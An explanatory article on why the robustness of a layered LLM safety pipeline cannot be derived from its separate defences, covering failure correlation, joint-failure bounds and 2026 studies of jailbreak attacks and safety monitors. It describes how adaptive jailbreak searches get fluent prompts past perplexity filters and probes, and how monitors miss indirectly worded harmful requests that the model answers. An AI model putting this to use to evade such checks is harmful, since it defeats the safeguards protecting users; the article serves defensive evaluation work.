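# Why the robustness of an LLM safety pipeline cannot be worked out from the robustness of its individual defences

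## What does a robustness figure for one defence measure?

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to decline requests whose answers could do serious harm, but people keep finding wordings, called *jailbreaks*, that draw out the harmful answer. Developers therefore put further defences around the model, which filter its inputs, check its outputs or add instructions in between. The model at the centre is the *target model*. The target model and all the defences around it, as deployed, make up a *stack*, or safety pipeline, and each defence in the stack is a *member*.

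Luo and Han (2026) point out in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that researchers have mostly tested these defences one at a time. A deployer with five defences may therefore have five robustness figures but none for the five together. The separate figures may not fill that gap, because each describes something quite narrow.

### The members and the veto

A pipeline usually runs the checks that need the least compute first. A *text filter* computes a statistic over the wording, often perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. Perplexity is high for machine-generated gibberish and low for ordinary prose. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that scores the target model's internal activations for signs of a harmful request. A *guard model* is a separate language model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not.

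Other defences change the target model's input. A *safety system prompt* adds a standing instruction, such as a reminder to refuse harmful requests. A *perturb-and-vote wrapper* sends the target model several slightly altered copies of the request. It then sorts the answers into refusals and compliances and returns one from the larger group. The method is based on the assumption that changing a few characters makes an adversarial wording fail. An *output classifier*, often the guard model again, checks the answer before the user gets it.

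Each blocking defence in a pipeline can stop a request on its own, so every request, harmful or harmless, has to get past all of them to succeed.

### A stack built for measurement

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, assembled seven members into a stack of this kind, attacked each member separately and then attacked the whole. Their paper appeared in August 2026. The figures below come from a later revision, which repeats the main attack searches three times with independent random seeds and whose results differ in places from the first version's. The members run in this order:

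| Member | What it does | When it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed likelihood filter | Text filter; scores how improbable the wording is, window by window | Score past a threshold |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Text filter; scores surface oddities in the text without a neural network | Score past a threshold |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | Two activation probes, at different depths of the target model | Score past a threshold |
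| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer; 8 billion parameters | Verdict of "not allowed" |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Safety system prompt | Never |
| Perturbation aggregator | Perturb-and-vote wrapper | Never |

The same seven components in a different order would make a different system, and Alotaibi and colleagues warn that an estimate from one order does not transfer to another.

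They used the 100 *behaviours* of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as harmful requests. A behaviour is one harmful request, which an adversary may word in many ways. The benchmark matches these with 100 harmless requests.

The two target models are Vicuna-7B, which is easy to attack successfully, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses many requests. Both are small and old, with about seven billion parameters and 2023 release dates, and Alotaibi and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to frontier models, proprietary stacks or multi-turn conversations. Weak models are still useful for studying method because they produce failures to count. Luo and Han left out the strongest proprietary models partly because attack success fell to nearly zero in pilot runs. Readers can learn a good deal from the seven-member stack about how to measure defences, but almost nothing about how strong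 today's products are.

### Counting successful attacks

The *attack success rate* is the share of behaviours for which an adversary obtains a harmful answer. The definition includes the number of tries the adversary gets, which differs between papers. If each try on each behaviour has a 10% chance of success, independent of the other tries, the rate averaged over tries is 10%. If a behaviour counts as a success for the adversary when any of ten tries works, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

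Attack success rate depends on the number of tries even when the harmful requests are plainly worded. When Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench to an undefended Vicuna model, they got harmful answers for 58% of behaviours with five tries each, 83% with fifteen and 98% with eighty. Alotaibi and colleagues sent Vicuna-7B the plain requests from the same benchmark, took one answer to each without random sampling, and got harmful answers to 7%. Different graders, and perhaps different releases of Vicuna, may account for some of that gap, but both 7% and 98% could be reported as Vicuna's attack success rate on plain requests.

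The *grader* is whatever labels an answer harmful or harmless, now usually another language model, and its labels can be inconsistent or wrong. In the seven-member study, pairs of identical calls to the main grader produced different labels 4.7% of the time. The grader also gave no label for 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader then labelled 167 of those harmful. Counting the unlabelled answers as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most members. One author also labelled 618 answers, mostly hard cases, without seeing the automatic labels. The grader had flagged 69% of the answers that the author considered harmful. Errors of that size cannot explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they can easily hide a difference of a few points between two middling defences.

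### Refusals and the threshold

The *false-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that get no answer, whether a filter blocks them or the target model declines them. Interpreting the rate for a single member therefore requires an *undefended control*, which is the target model tested alone on the same inputs. In the seven-member study, the likelihood filter has a false-refusal rate of 8% on the 100 harmless requests even though it blocks none of them, because Vicuna-7B declines eight by itself.

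Filters and probes produce a score and block when it crosses a chosen *threshold*. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. An attack success rate therefore means little without the false-refusal rate at the same threshold, and a fair comparison of two defences holds the false-refusal rate equal. The natural choice for that rate is the deployer's *refusal budget*, the highest false-refusal rate the deployer will accept. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, criticises existing evaluations for neglecting operating constraints like this one, and scores guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together.

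A threshold that gives a low false positive rate on one set of requests can also give a much higher rate on another. Alotaibi and colleagues set their four scored members to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the collection, 15% of a set of harmless requests chosen to test over-refusal, and 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

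### Another adversary, another target model

Even at a given threshold, the figure applies only to one adversary and one target model. Some tests use a *fixed* list of attacks, prepared in advance. An *adaptive* adversary optimises against the defence or stack it faces. The main adversary in the seven-member study is adaptive. It searches for fluent wordings, evaluates a median of 720 candidates per behaviour, and counts a wording as usable only if the defence lets it through. For comparison, Alotaibi and colleagues also ran two fixed attacks, one using the plain requests and the other adding the same machine-optimised suffix to every request.

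With its threshold unchanged, the likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts with the suffix and none of the 100 fluent ones. Testing it only on prompts with the suffix would have made it look like a perfect defence. The middle-layer probe, used with Vicuna-7B, blocked 89 of the plain requests, 22 of those with the suffix, and none of the fluent prompts.

Adaptive adversaries differ, so a defence's result against one good adaptive attack does not settle how it will do against others. Against the fluent search, the guard model cut attack success on Vicuna-7B from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and colleagues then tried an adversary in which another language model rewrites the requests, with a median of 24 candidates per behaviour. This adversary succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model and 19% with the guard model in place. A larger search budget cannot explain why the rewriting adversary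 did better against the guard model, since its budget was a thirtieth of the fluent search's.

A defence can work better around one target model than another. In a run that compared identical prompts, the perturbation aggregator lowered the rate of harmful answers from Vicuna-7B from 76% to 54%. On the corresponding prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat, the rate rose from 15% to 17%.

A change of target model can also flatter a defence that has done nothing. The middle-layer probe blocks none of the fluent prompts around Vicuna-7B and about half of them around Llama-2-7b-chat, which looks like a large improvement. But the blocked prompts belonged to 48 behaviours for which the search had found no wording that evaded the probe, and the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat had given a harmful answer on only one of the 48. Nearly all of the attacks that the probe blocked were going to fail anyway. (The two text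 filters and the guard model's check on requests inspect only the prompt, so their decision on a given prompt is the same around any target model. What happens to the prompts they admit is not.)

### Why developers stack defences

Every defence fails against some attacks, so it is natural to use several. Suppose two defences each admit 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first defence. If the second stops 90% of those 100, 10 get past both, or 1% of the total. A third defence that stopped 90% of those 10 would bring the figure to 0.1%. By this calculation, a deployer can build a strong pipeline from mediocre defences.

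Layering defences has prominent support. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update for policymakers on managing AI risks, Bengio (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth" to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails, and holds that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the 2026 report illustrates the idea with a Swiss cheese diagram, in which each layer has holes that the other layers can make up for. Layering is also practical because, as *SoK* notes, guardrails work without changing the target model's weights, so a deployer can add them to a model that somebody else trained.

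Tests of assembled pipelines partly support this hope. Luo and Han measured how much different combinations of defences reduced the success of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The strongest single guard cut attack success by 80% on average. A pipeline of two input guards, a safety prompt and three output guards cut it by 97%, with about the same loss of answer quality on ordinary requests. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the pipeline cut attack success by 100% and 96%. It also refused about 8% of 250 harmless test prompts, although neither model refused any of them without the pipeline.

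That is real evidence that a well-chosen stack can outperform its best member. It is weaker evidence about adaptive adversaries, because Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They also obtained the 97% by attacking the combination, not by multiplying the members' separate figures. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the second defence stops the attacks that got past the first as reliably as it stops attacks in general, and the attacks that got past the first are not a random sample.

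## When could component figures be combined into a figure for the stack?

The error from multiplying two defences' failure rates depends on how often they fail together, and a short formula gives its size.

Here a member *fails* on an input if the adversary gets a harmful answer when that member is the only defence around the target model.

### The joint failure rate of two members

A tester can give both members the same inputs and record each member's results in a column, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of each column is that member's failure rate, p₁ or p₂. Multiplying the columns row by row gives a 1 only where both members failed, so the average of these products is the joint failure rate.

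The *covariance* of two columns is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. The joint failure rate is therefore p₁p₂ plus the covariance. The *failure correlation*, phi, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two columns, and a column of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Substituting gives:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

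If phi, the correlation between two defences' failures, is zero, multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail. If phi is positive, they fail together more often than the product predicts. If it is negative, each is more likely to hold where the other fails, so they fail together less often than the product predicts.

In the first version of their study, Alotaibi and colleagues ran the fluent search separately against each member. It succeeded on 66 of 100 behaviours against the likelihood filter and on 68 against the middle-layer probe. If these failures were independent, both searches would have succeeded on a share of 0.66 × 0.68 = 0.449 of the behaviours, but the actual share was 0.580. Dividing the excess of 0.131 by the product of the standard deviations, 0.221, gives a phi of about 0.59.

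The error from multiplying grows, in relative terms, as the members get stronger:

| Failure rate of each member | Product | Joint rate if phi = 0.1 | Joint rate if phi = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

A correlation of 0.1 between two defences hardly matters if each fails half the time, but if each fails 1% of the time, it makes the rate of joint failure about eleven times the product of their individual failure rates. A small correlation therefore causes the largest relative error when the defences are strong, which is also when deployers have the most to gain from multiplying.

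A small correlation between strong defences is also hard to rule out. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of models of redundant software, that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in a thousand takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. A rate of one in ten thousand takes about 46,000, whereas JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours.

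Phi does not remove the need for a joint test, either. A tester can compute it only from the line-by-line results, and can count the joint failures directly from those same results. A value of phi from another study would be valid only if the two components failed together to the same degree in both settings.

With three or more members, the individual failure rates and the correlation of every pair are still not enough to determine how often all the members fail together. Suppose three members each fail on half the inputs and phi is zero for all three pairs. If the third member fails exactly where just one of the other two fails, all three never fail together, but if it fails exactly where both or neither of the others fail, all three fail together on 25% of the inputs. Multiplying the three failure rates gives 12.5% in both cases.

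### Limits that hold whatever the correlation

Two failure rates measured on the same inputs limit the joint failure rate to a range. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because any input on which both members fail is one on which the stronger member fails. It also cannot be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1. In the example, the filter held on 34 behaviours. Even if the probe failed on all 34, its other 34 failures had to be on behaviours where the filter also failed. The joint rate therefore had to lie between 0.34 and 0.66, whatever the correlation.

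For n members the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ the smallest of the n rates

The lower limit soon becomes useless. The six members of the first version other than the guard model had failure rates of 35%, 54%, 60%, 60%, 66% and 68%. For those rates, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 35%. Multiplying the rates gives 3%, but all six members, each under its own attack, failed on 19% of behaviours.

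The limits on the joint failure rate also restrict phi. For the filter and the probe, phi could only have been between about −0.49 and 0.96. For the filter and the token-anomaly statistic, which failed on 66% and 35% of behaviours respectively, phi could be at most 0.53. At that value, the filter fails everywhere the token-anomaly statistic fails, so adding the filter gains nothing. A phi of 0.5 would therefore mean near-total overlap for the filter and the token-anomaly statistic, but only a moderate association for the filter and the probe. If a component always fails or never fails, phi is undefined because that component's results do not vary. The upper and lower limits are then equal, so they give the joint rate exactly.

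The upper limit means that, on fixed inputs, a stack whose members can only veto never admits more than its best member does. Adding a veto can stop an attack but cannot make a failed one succeed. The order of the vetoes does not change what gets through, though it does affect how much computation the stack uses.

If the measured figure for a stack falls outside the limits by more than chance and grading errors can explain, at least one assumption behind the calculation was false. A figure inside the limits is much weaker evidence that the assumptions were true, because it could fall within a range as wide as 0.34 to 0.66 even if many of them were wrong.

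### What the calculation requires

To combine component figures into a figure for the stack, we need each defence's result on each of the same inputs. Headline rates from different benchmarks have no joint distribution to recover, and those from the same benchmark give only upper and lower limits on the combined rate unless the testers also publish the individual results. Even the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice. In their revised study, Alotaibi and colleagues sent 700 prompts back through the members that had faced them in the original attacks. Although they had turned off random sampling, 6.3% of the answers changed, because two possible next words were sometimes almost tied and the way the computer grouped the prompts affected which one was chosen.

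The figures must also come from tests against the same adversary, with the same number of tries. Suppose a deployer multiplies the likelihood filter's attack success rate against the machine-optimised suffix, which is zero, by the probe's rate against fluent prompts. The product and the upper limit are both zero, but an adversary who writes fluent prompts gets past the filter every time.

Running the same attack program on each member of the stack does not fully solve this problem. If the adversary is adaptive, adding a member changes the prompts the attack produces as well as the checks they face. The rule that a veto can only help holds for a fixed list of prompts, but a deployer cannot use it to predict which prompts a search will produce next.

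The component figures must come from tests that use the deployed stack's target model and thresholds. A probe reads the target model's activations, so a new target model requires new measurements. A change in thresholds is easier to overlook. Adding a filter may cause more harmless requests to be refused, and a deployer who caps these refusals may have to loosen all the filters to compensate. The original figures would then describe stricter filters than the ones in use.

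Finally, the members must do nothing except veto. A safety system prompt and a perturb-and-vote wrapper both change what the target model receives. With both in place, the model may give an answer that it gave in neither member's separate test, so the two columns contain no information about it. Alotaibi and colleagues point out in the first version that the formula describes members judging one input in parallel, whereas a deployed stack runs them in sequence and some of them change what comes next.

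The veto rule also fails for a common design that saves computing power. A lightweight check screens every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a heavier check. If the lightweight check clears 10% of successful attacks, the pipeline admits at least 10%, even if the heavier check would have missed only 3% on its own. The pipeline admits more than its best member on fixed inputs because the heavier check cannot veto requests that the lightweight check has cleared.

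### Same behaviour, same prompt, same stack

The figure of 0.580 in the worked example needs some care. The search succeeded on those behaviours against both the filter and the probe, but in separate attacks and generally with different prompts. The formula correctly relates the two columns, but it does not follow that a stack of the filter and the probe would fail on 58% of behaviours. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

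| Quantity | How to measure it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the same behaviour | Attack each member separately and count the behaviours on which all of them failed | Whether any one prompt gets past all of them |
| Failure on the same prompt | Give every member the same prompts | What an adversary would find by searching again |
| Failure of the assembled stack | Attack the whole stack | Which members were responsible for the result |

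The *intersection estimate* is the share of behaviours in the top row. It is tempting to use because deployers can calculate it without building the stack.

Alotaibi and colleagues measured all three in the revised study. After the separate attacks, they took the 800 final prompts from one set of eight searches, seven against the members and one against the undefended target model, and gave them all to every member. They also attacked the full stack, the stack without its guard model, and several pairs of members.

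An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a search against a filter finds a successful prompt for each of 100 behaviours, all in ordinary prose, and a probe would have blocked every one. A search against the probe finds a successful prompt for each of the same behaviours, all in strange wording, and the filter would have blocked all of those. The intersection estimate is 100%, because each defence failed on every behaviour. But if a tester gives all 200 prompts to both defences, no prompt gets past both, and phi is −1.

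Neither number determines what happens when an adversary attacks the filter and the probe together. The stack may let nothing through, because no wording is both ordinary enough to pass the filter and harmless-looking enough to pass the probe. Or it may fail on all 100 behaviours, because such a wording exists for each one. Neither search was designed to find such wordings, since each targeted only one defence.

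The intersection estimate would at least be an upper limit on the stack's failures if the adversary always found a successful prompt when one exists and the stack could only veto. Any prompt that gets past such a stack also gets past each member alone, so every behaviour on which the stack fails is also in the intersection. A real search sometimes finds no successful prompt against one member even though one exists. The intersection then leaves out that behaviour, although the stack could fail on it.

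Results on shared prompts have the opposite limitation, as they can prove that a stack has a weakness but cannot rule one out. If one prompt gets past every member of a veto-only stack, anyone who has that prompt can defeat the stack on that behaviour. If none does, a new search could still find one, because the earlier searches optimised their prompts against single members.

The result for the assembled stack does not determine the other two quantities either. A stack might let no attacks through because one defence blocks them all, or because two mediocre defences each block the attacks that the other misses. The intersection estimate would be zero in the first case and could be 100% in the second.

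### Why separately built parts fail together

Defences with different designs and developers, such as a likelihood filter and a guard model, do not necessarily fail independently. Software engineers once hoped for independent failures from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and do so independently, both fail on one input in a million.

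Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

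Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than independence predicts, and on some cases eight of them failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, independent failures would have produced a case with eight failures in only about one in 5,000 repetitions of the experiment. As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied each other's mistakes. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

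Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues say that later experiments also found dependent failures, but they stress that redundancy still helped. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

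Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, model how programs written independently can still have dependent failures. They assign each input a *difficulty*, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on an input of difficulty d with probability d². Their joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of d², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives only the square of the average and leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

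The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. Suppose an attack elicits half the behaviours in a test set with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, whichever of two defences is in place. For any given behaviour, separate attacks on the two defences succeed independently. Each defence fails 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 25%. The true rate is half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1², or 41%.

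The difference arises because a failure by the first member raises the chance that the behaviour belongs to the vulnerable half to 90%. The chance that the second member also fails is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, instead of 50%. Phi is 0.64 in this example even though the members share no mechanism, so a high phi is poor evidence that two defences have the same flaw.

This example also shows how the intersection estimate can be too low. Suppose neither member has any effect, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 reflect only the target model and chance in the attack's search. An attack on the assembled pair would then succeed on 50% of behaviours, the same as against the target model alone, but intersecting the results of two separate attacks gives an estimate of 41%.

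Uneven difficulty can matter even more when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The others cause failures with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives 0.0034% for how often two programs fail together, but the correct figure is 0.37%. The second program therefore removes about a third of the first one's failures, although the multiplied figure implies that it removes nearly all of them.

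In an LLM pipeline, the target model itself creates uneven difficulty because it refuses some prompts without any help. Those refusals count as successes for every defence tested around it. In the revised study, the undefended Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers for 74% of behaviours under the fluent attack. Two filters that never blocked anything would each have a failure rate of 74% on the same prompts. Multiplying those rates would give 55% for the pair, but the pair would still fail on 74%. The 19 points of apparent protection come from counting the target model's refusals twice.

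### When weaknesses differ by type of attack

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, uneven difficulty always makes failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent, because both programs come from the same process and tend to fail on the same inputs. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies a more general version, in which this need not happen, to two intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for attacks. Each detector has its own probability of missing each attack. The rate at which both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of these probabilities. The covariance is negative if one detector tends to be strong where the other is weak, so a well-chosen pair can miss fewer attacks than it would if the detectors failed independently.

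Littlewood and Strigini also show how separate figures for two detectors could be combined. A tester can measure each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, multiply the two rates within each type, and average the products according to how common the types are. This gives the rate at which both detectors miss an attack, provided that, within each type, at least one detector is about equally likely to miss every attack. Without that assumption, averaging the smaller of the two miss rates for each type in the same way still gives an upper limit on the rate at which both miss.

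Suppose half of all attacks carry a machine-made suffix and half are fluent prose. A filter misses none of the suffix attacks and all of the fluent ones. An imaginary second defence misses 90% of the suffix attacks and 10% of the fluent ones. Each misses 50% overall, so the product of the overall rates is 25% and the general upper limit on the pair's miss rate is 50%. Multiplying the rates within each type and then averaging gives (0.5 × 0 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 1 × 0.1), or 5%. The overall rates don't show that the second defence catches most of the attacks the filter misses.

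But the 5% depends on the mix of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix. If all attackers switch to fluent prose, the pair misses 10% of attacks. A deployer can allow for that by using the rate for the worst type of attack instead of the average. But reweighting the existing figures cannot account for an adversary who searches against the assembled pair and finds a type of attack the tests did not include.

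## Do different defences fail on the same requests?

In theory, two defences can fail together more often or less often than they would by chance, so only measurement can show which is true of LLM defences. Two studies from 2026 provide most of the direct evidence. One attacked seven defences separately and compared the behaviours on which each failed. The other compared the harmful requests that a model answers with those that its monitors miss, without searching for attacks.

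### Fifteen positive correlations

Before running any attacks for the first version of their study, Alotaibi and colleagues recorded their predictions that members of the same kind, such as the two activation probes, would fail on the same behaviours, and that members of different kinds would fail independently. The seven members make 21 pairs, but the guard model failed on only one behaviour in 100, which is too few for a meaningful correlation. Excluding its six pairs left 15 to compare.

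The failure correlation, phi, ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs of defences. It was highest for the two probes, which failed on 68% and 60% of behaviours individually. Both failed on 58%, compared with the 41% expected if their failures were independent. For the 13 pairs that combined different kinds of defence, phi ranged from 0.30 to 0.62. It was 0.62 for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, even though the filter uses the wording and the probe uses the target model's activations.

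Alotaibi and colleagues suspected the target model, which all the defences share. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. If every defence depends on this shallow training, an attack that gets past it defeats them all, however different their designs. Deployers would then be unable to remove the weakness by choosing different defences.

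Alotaibi and colleagues also tested whether defences fail together because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. For each pair, they grouped the behaviours by how many of the other members had failed on them, then checked whether the pair's failures were correlated within each group. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the two probes still failed together more often than chance predicts. This result depended on how they graded answers and set thresholds. When the grader judged every answer five times and they used the majority label, three pairs passed the test. When they set the thresholds on a separate collection of harmless requests, only the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe passed. They therefore withdrew the claim that similar mechanisms cause shared failures.

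### Repeating the attack with no defence

Another problem with the first version was that its attack searches shared a sequence of random numbers. If two members neither blocked nor changed prompts, the program ran the same search against both and found the same prompts, so their failures agreed for a reason unrelated to the defences. For the revision, Alotaibi and colleagues gave each search its own random numbers and ran the whole set three times.

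Phi for the 15 pairs without the guard model then ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, with an average of 0.585. These values may not indicate substantial shared weakness, because repeated attacks on a model with no defence gave similarly correlated results. Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the undefended Vicuna-7B three times, and the results of two runs correlated at 0.620 on average. That correlation reflects only how consistently the attack succeeds on the same behaviours and how consistently the grader labels the answers. Most of the inconsistency comes from the attack, since two sets of labels for identical answers correlated at 0.926.

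Five of the 15 pairs were above the control value of 0.620 and ten were below it. The two probes were again the highest pair, but they exceeded the control by only 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three estimates behind the control (0.564 to 0.658). When Alotaibi and colleagues replaced the grader's labels with one author's wherever those were available, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair was above it.

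The members are still far from independent. With a phi of 0.585, multiplying their failure rates gives a badly wrong result, whatever causes the overlap. The repeat-run control shows only that the experiment cannot trace the overlap to the defences, because repeated runs of the same attack overlap just as much with no defences in place.

This result also does not rule out a shared weakness. The 95% confidence interval for one pair in one run was typically about 0.34 wide, so a moderate excess could easily go unnoticed. Most of these members also barely hindered the fluent attack, so attacking two of them separately was almost the same as attacking the undefended model twice. A phi close to the control was therefore likely for those pairs from the start.

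The six pairs that include the guard model had phi values between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard model failed too rarely under this attack for phi to be very informative, so these values do not prove that it complements the other defences.

The results on Vicuna-7B were similar with a different adversary, another language model that rewrote the requests. Two runs against the undefended model, the control, correlated at only 0.296, and one pair of defences exceeded that, by 0.030. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the comparison was unreliable because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviours without a defence. After two runs, Alotaibi and colleagues had a control correlation of 0.504. No pair of defences exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna-7B result. A third run gave two more estimates of the control, 0.237 and 0.171, so the confirmation did not hold.

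### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

The repeat-run control does not explain why the attack keeps succeeding on the same behaviours. The obvious possible explanation is that some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, and Alotaibi and colleagues used two methods to estimate how much this contributes.

The first uses a *partial correlation*. It measures each behaviour's difficulty by the share of undefended runs in which the behaviour succeeded, then removes the part of each member's results that this share predicts. The average phi between the remainders was 0.171, down from 0.585 before the adjustment. By this measure, difficulty accounts for 71% of the association.

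The second method fits a statistical model to all the results at once:

log-odds of a successful attack = effect of the member + effect of the behaviour

In this model, members can differ in strength and behaviours can differ in difficulty, but failures are otherwise independent. The fitted model predicts an average phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed 0.585. By either method, difficulty therefore leaves only a small part of the correlation on Vicuna-7B unexplained.

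By the first method, difficulty accounted for much less of the association on Llama-2-7b-chat. The average phi fell from 0.285 to 0.187, a drop of 34%. For the rewriting adversary on Vicuna-7B, the drop was 48%. Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that the share due to difficulty depends on the setting. They argue that the choice of behaviour dominates the results when an attack can succeed on almost every behaviour.

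Noise probably also explains part of the drop. Three runs of an erratic attack give a poor estimate of how difficult a behaviour is, so controlling for that estimate removes only part of the effect of difficulty. Suppose that difficulty is the only thing any two runs have in common, and call the correlation between them r. The squared correlation between one run and the average of three undefended runs is then c² = 3r²/(1 + 2r), and the partial correlation is (r − c²)/(1 − c²). If r is 0.620, as in the Vicuna-7B control, the method removes about 65% of the correlation. If r is 0.304, the average for Llama-2-7b-chat, it removes about 48%, even though difficulty is still the only cause. So the fall from 71% to 34% does not mean that difficulty mattered half as much on the second model.

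Some of the remaining overlap could come from the grader, which labelled every member's results, or from the benchmark, whose harmful and harmless requests are in matched pairs. The weakness shared through the target model also remains possible, since Alotaibi and colleagues say only that their measurements can be explained without it.

### Monitors and the requests a model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, looked for failures shared by monitors and the target model. The model's own refusals are also a defence, so a monitor that flags only what the model would refuse anyway adds no protection. Karne measured *recall*, the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, separately for requests that the model answers and those it refuses.

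The test set has 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each is worded at three levels of *explicitness* (how directly the wording states the aim): indirect, direct and blunt. Two language models checked that the request itself stayed the same across the three versions. Two people then checked a sample of 100, and one judged the request unchanged in 97% of cases and the other in 100%. They mostly agreed on which version was least explicit, but were much less consistent in telling direct versions from blunt ones. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore the most reliable part of the design.

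The main target model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered at least one softer version.

Karne graded each answer against the original request, because softer wording may make a request milder, and the model may then be right to answer it. Two automated graders both judged the answer harmful in 297 of the 344 cases.

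Karne tested four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares the target model's activations on a request with its average activations on known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold let it flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The results for indirect wording were:

| Monitor | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
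|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

(The last column also includes the few requests among the 344 that the model answered only in direct wording.)

Every monitor did worse on the requests that the target model answered, which are the ones that matter, than on those it refused. The gap was widest for Llama Guard 3, which caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones. It was narrowest for gpt-oss-safeguard, at 1.1 times, although that guard's ratio was 2.0 on directly worded requests. The two probes and Latent Guard read the target model's activations, but they still had wider gaps than three of the four guard models.

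The gap might reflect severity, since the requests the model answered at a given level may be milder than those it refused, and the guards may be more likely to flag severe requests. Karne split the results into eight categories of harm and found that in each one the four guards together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. In some categories, a few individual guards caught answered requests more often. Letting the guards flag more harmless prompts, up to 10%, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

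### A shared reliance on explicit wording

Karne attributes the overlap in failures to how explicitly requests are worded. As the wording softened, the target model answered more requests and every monitor flagged fewer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests and 15% of indirect ones.

The same change is visible in the models' activations. Karne measured how far each request lay along the direction from a model's average activations on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones, in standard deviations of the harmless readings. In the target model, indirect requests averaged 3.1 when the model refused them and 1.2 when it answered. The 344 requests scored 3.8 lower on average in the softer wording that the model answered than in their blunt wording. Latent Guard flags requests that score above 2.1 on this same measure, so it was bound to miss most of what the model answers. In Qwen3Guard,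 a separate model, the softer wordings of the 344 requests scored 2.1 lower, in that guard's own units.

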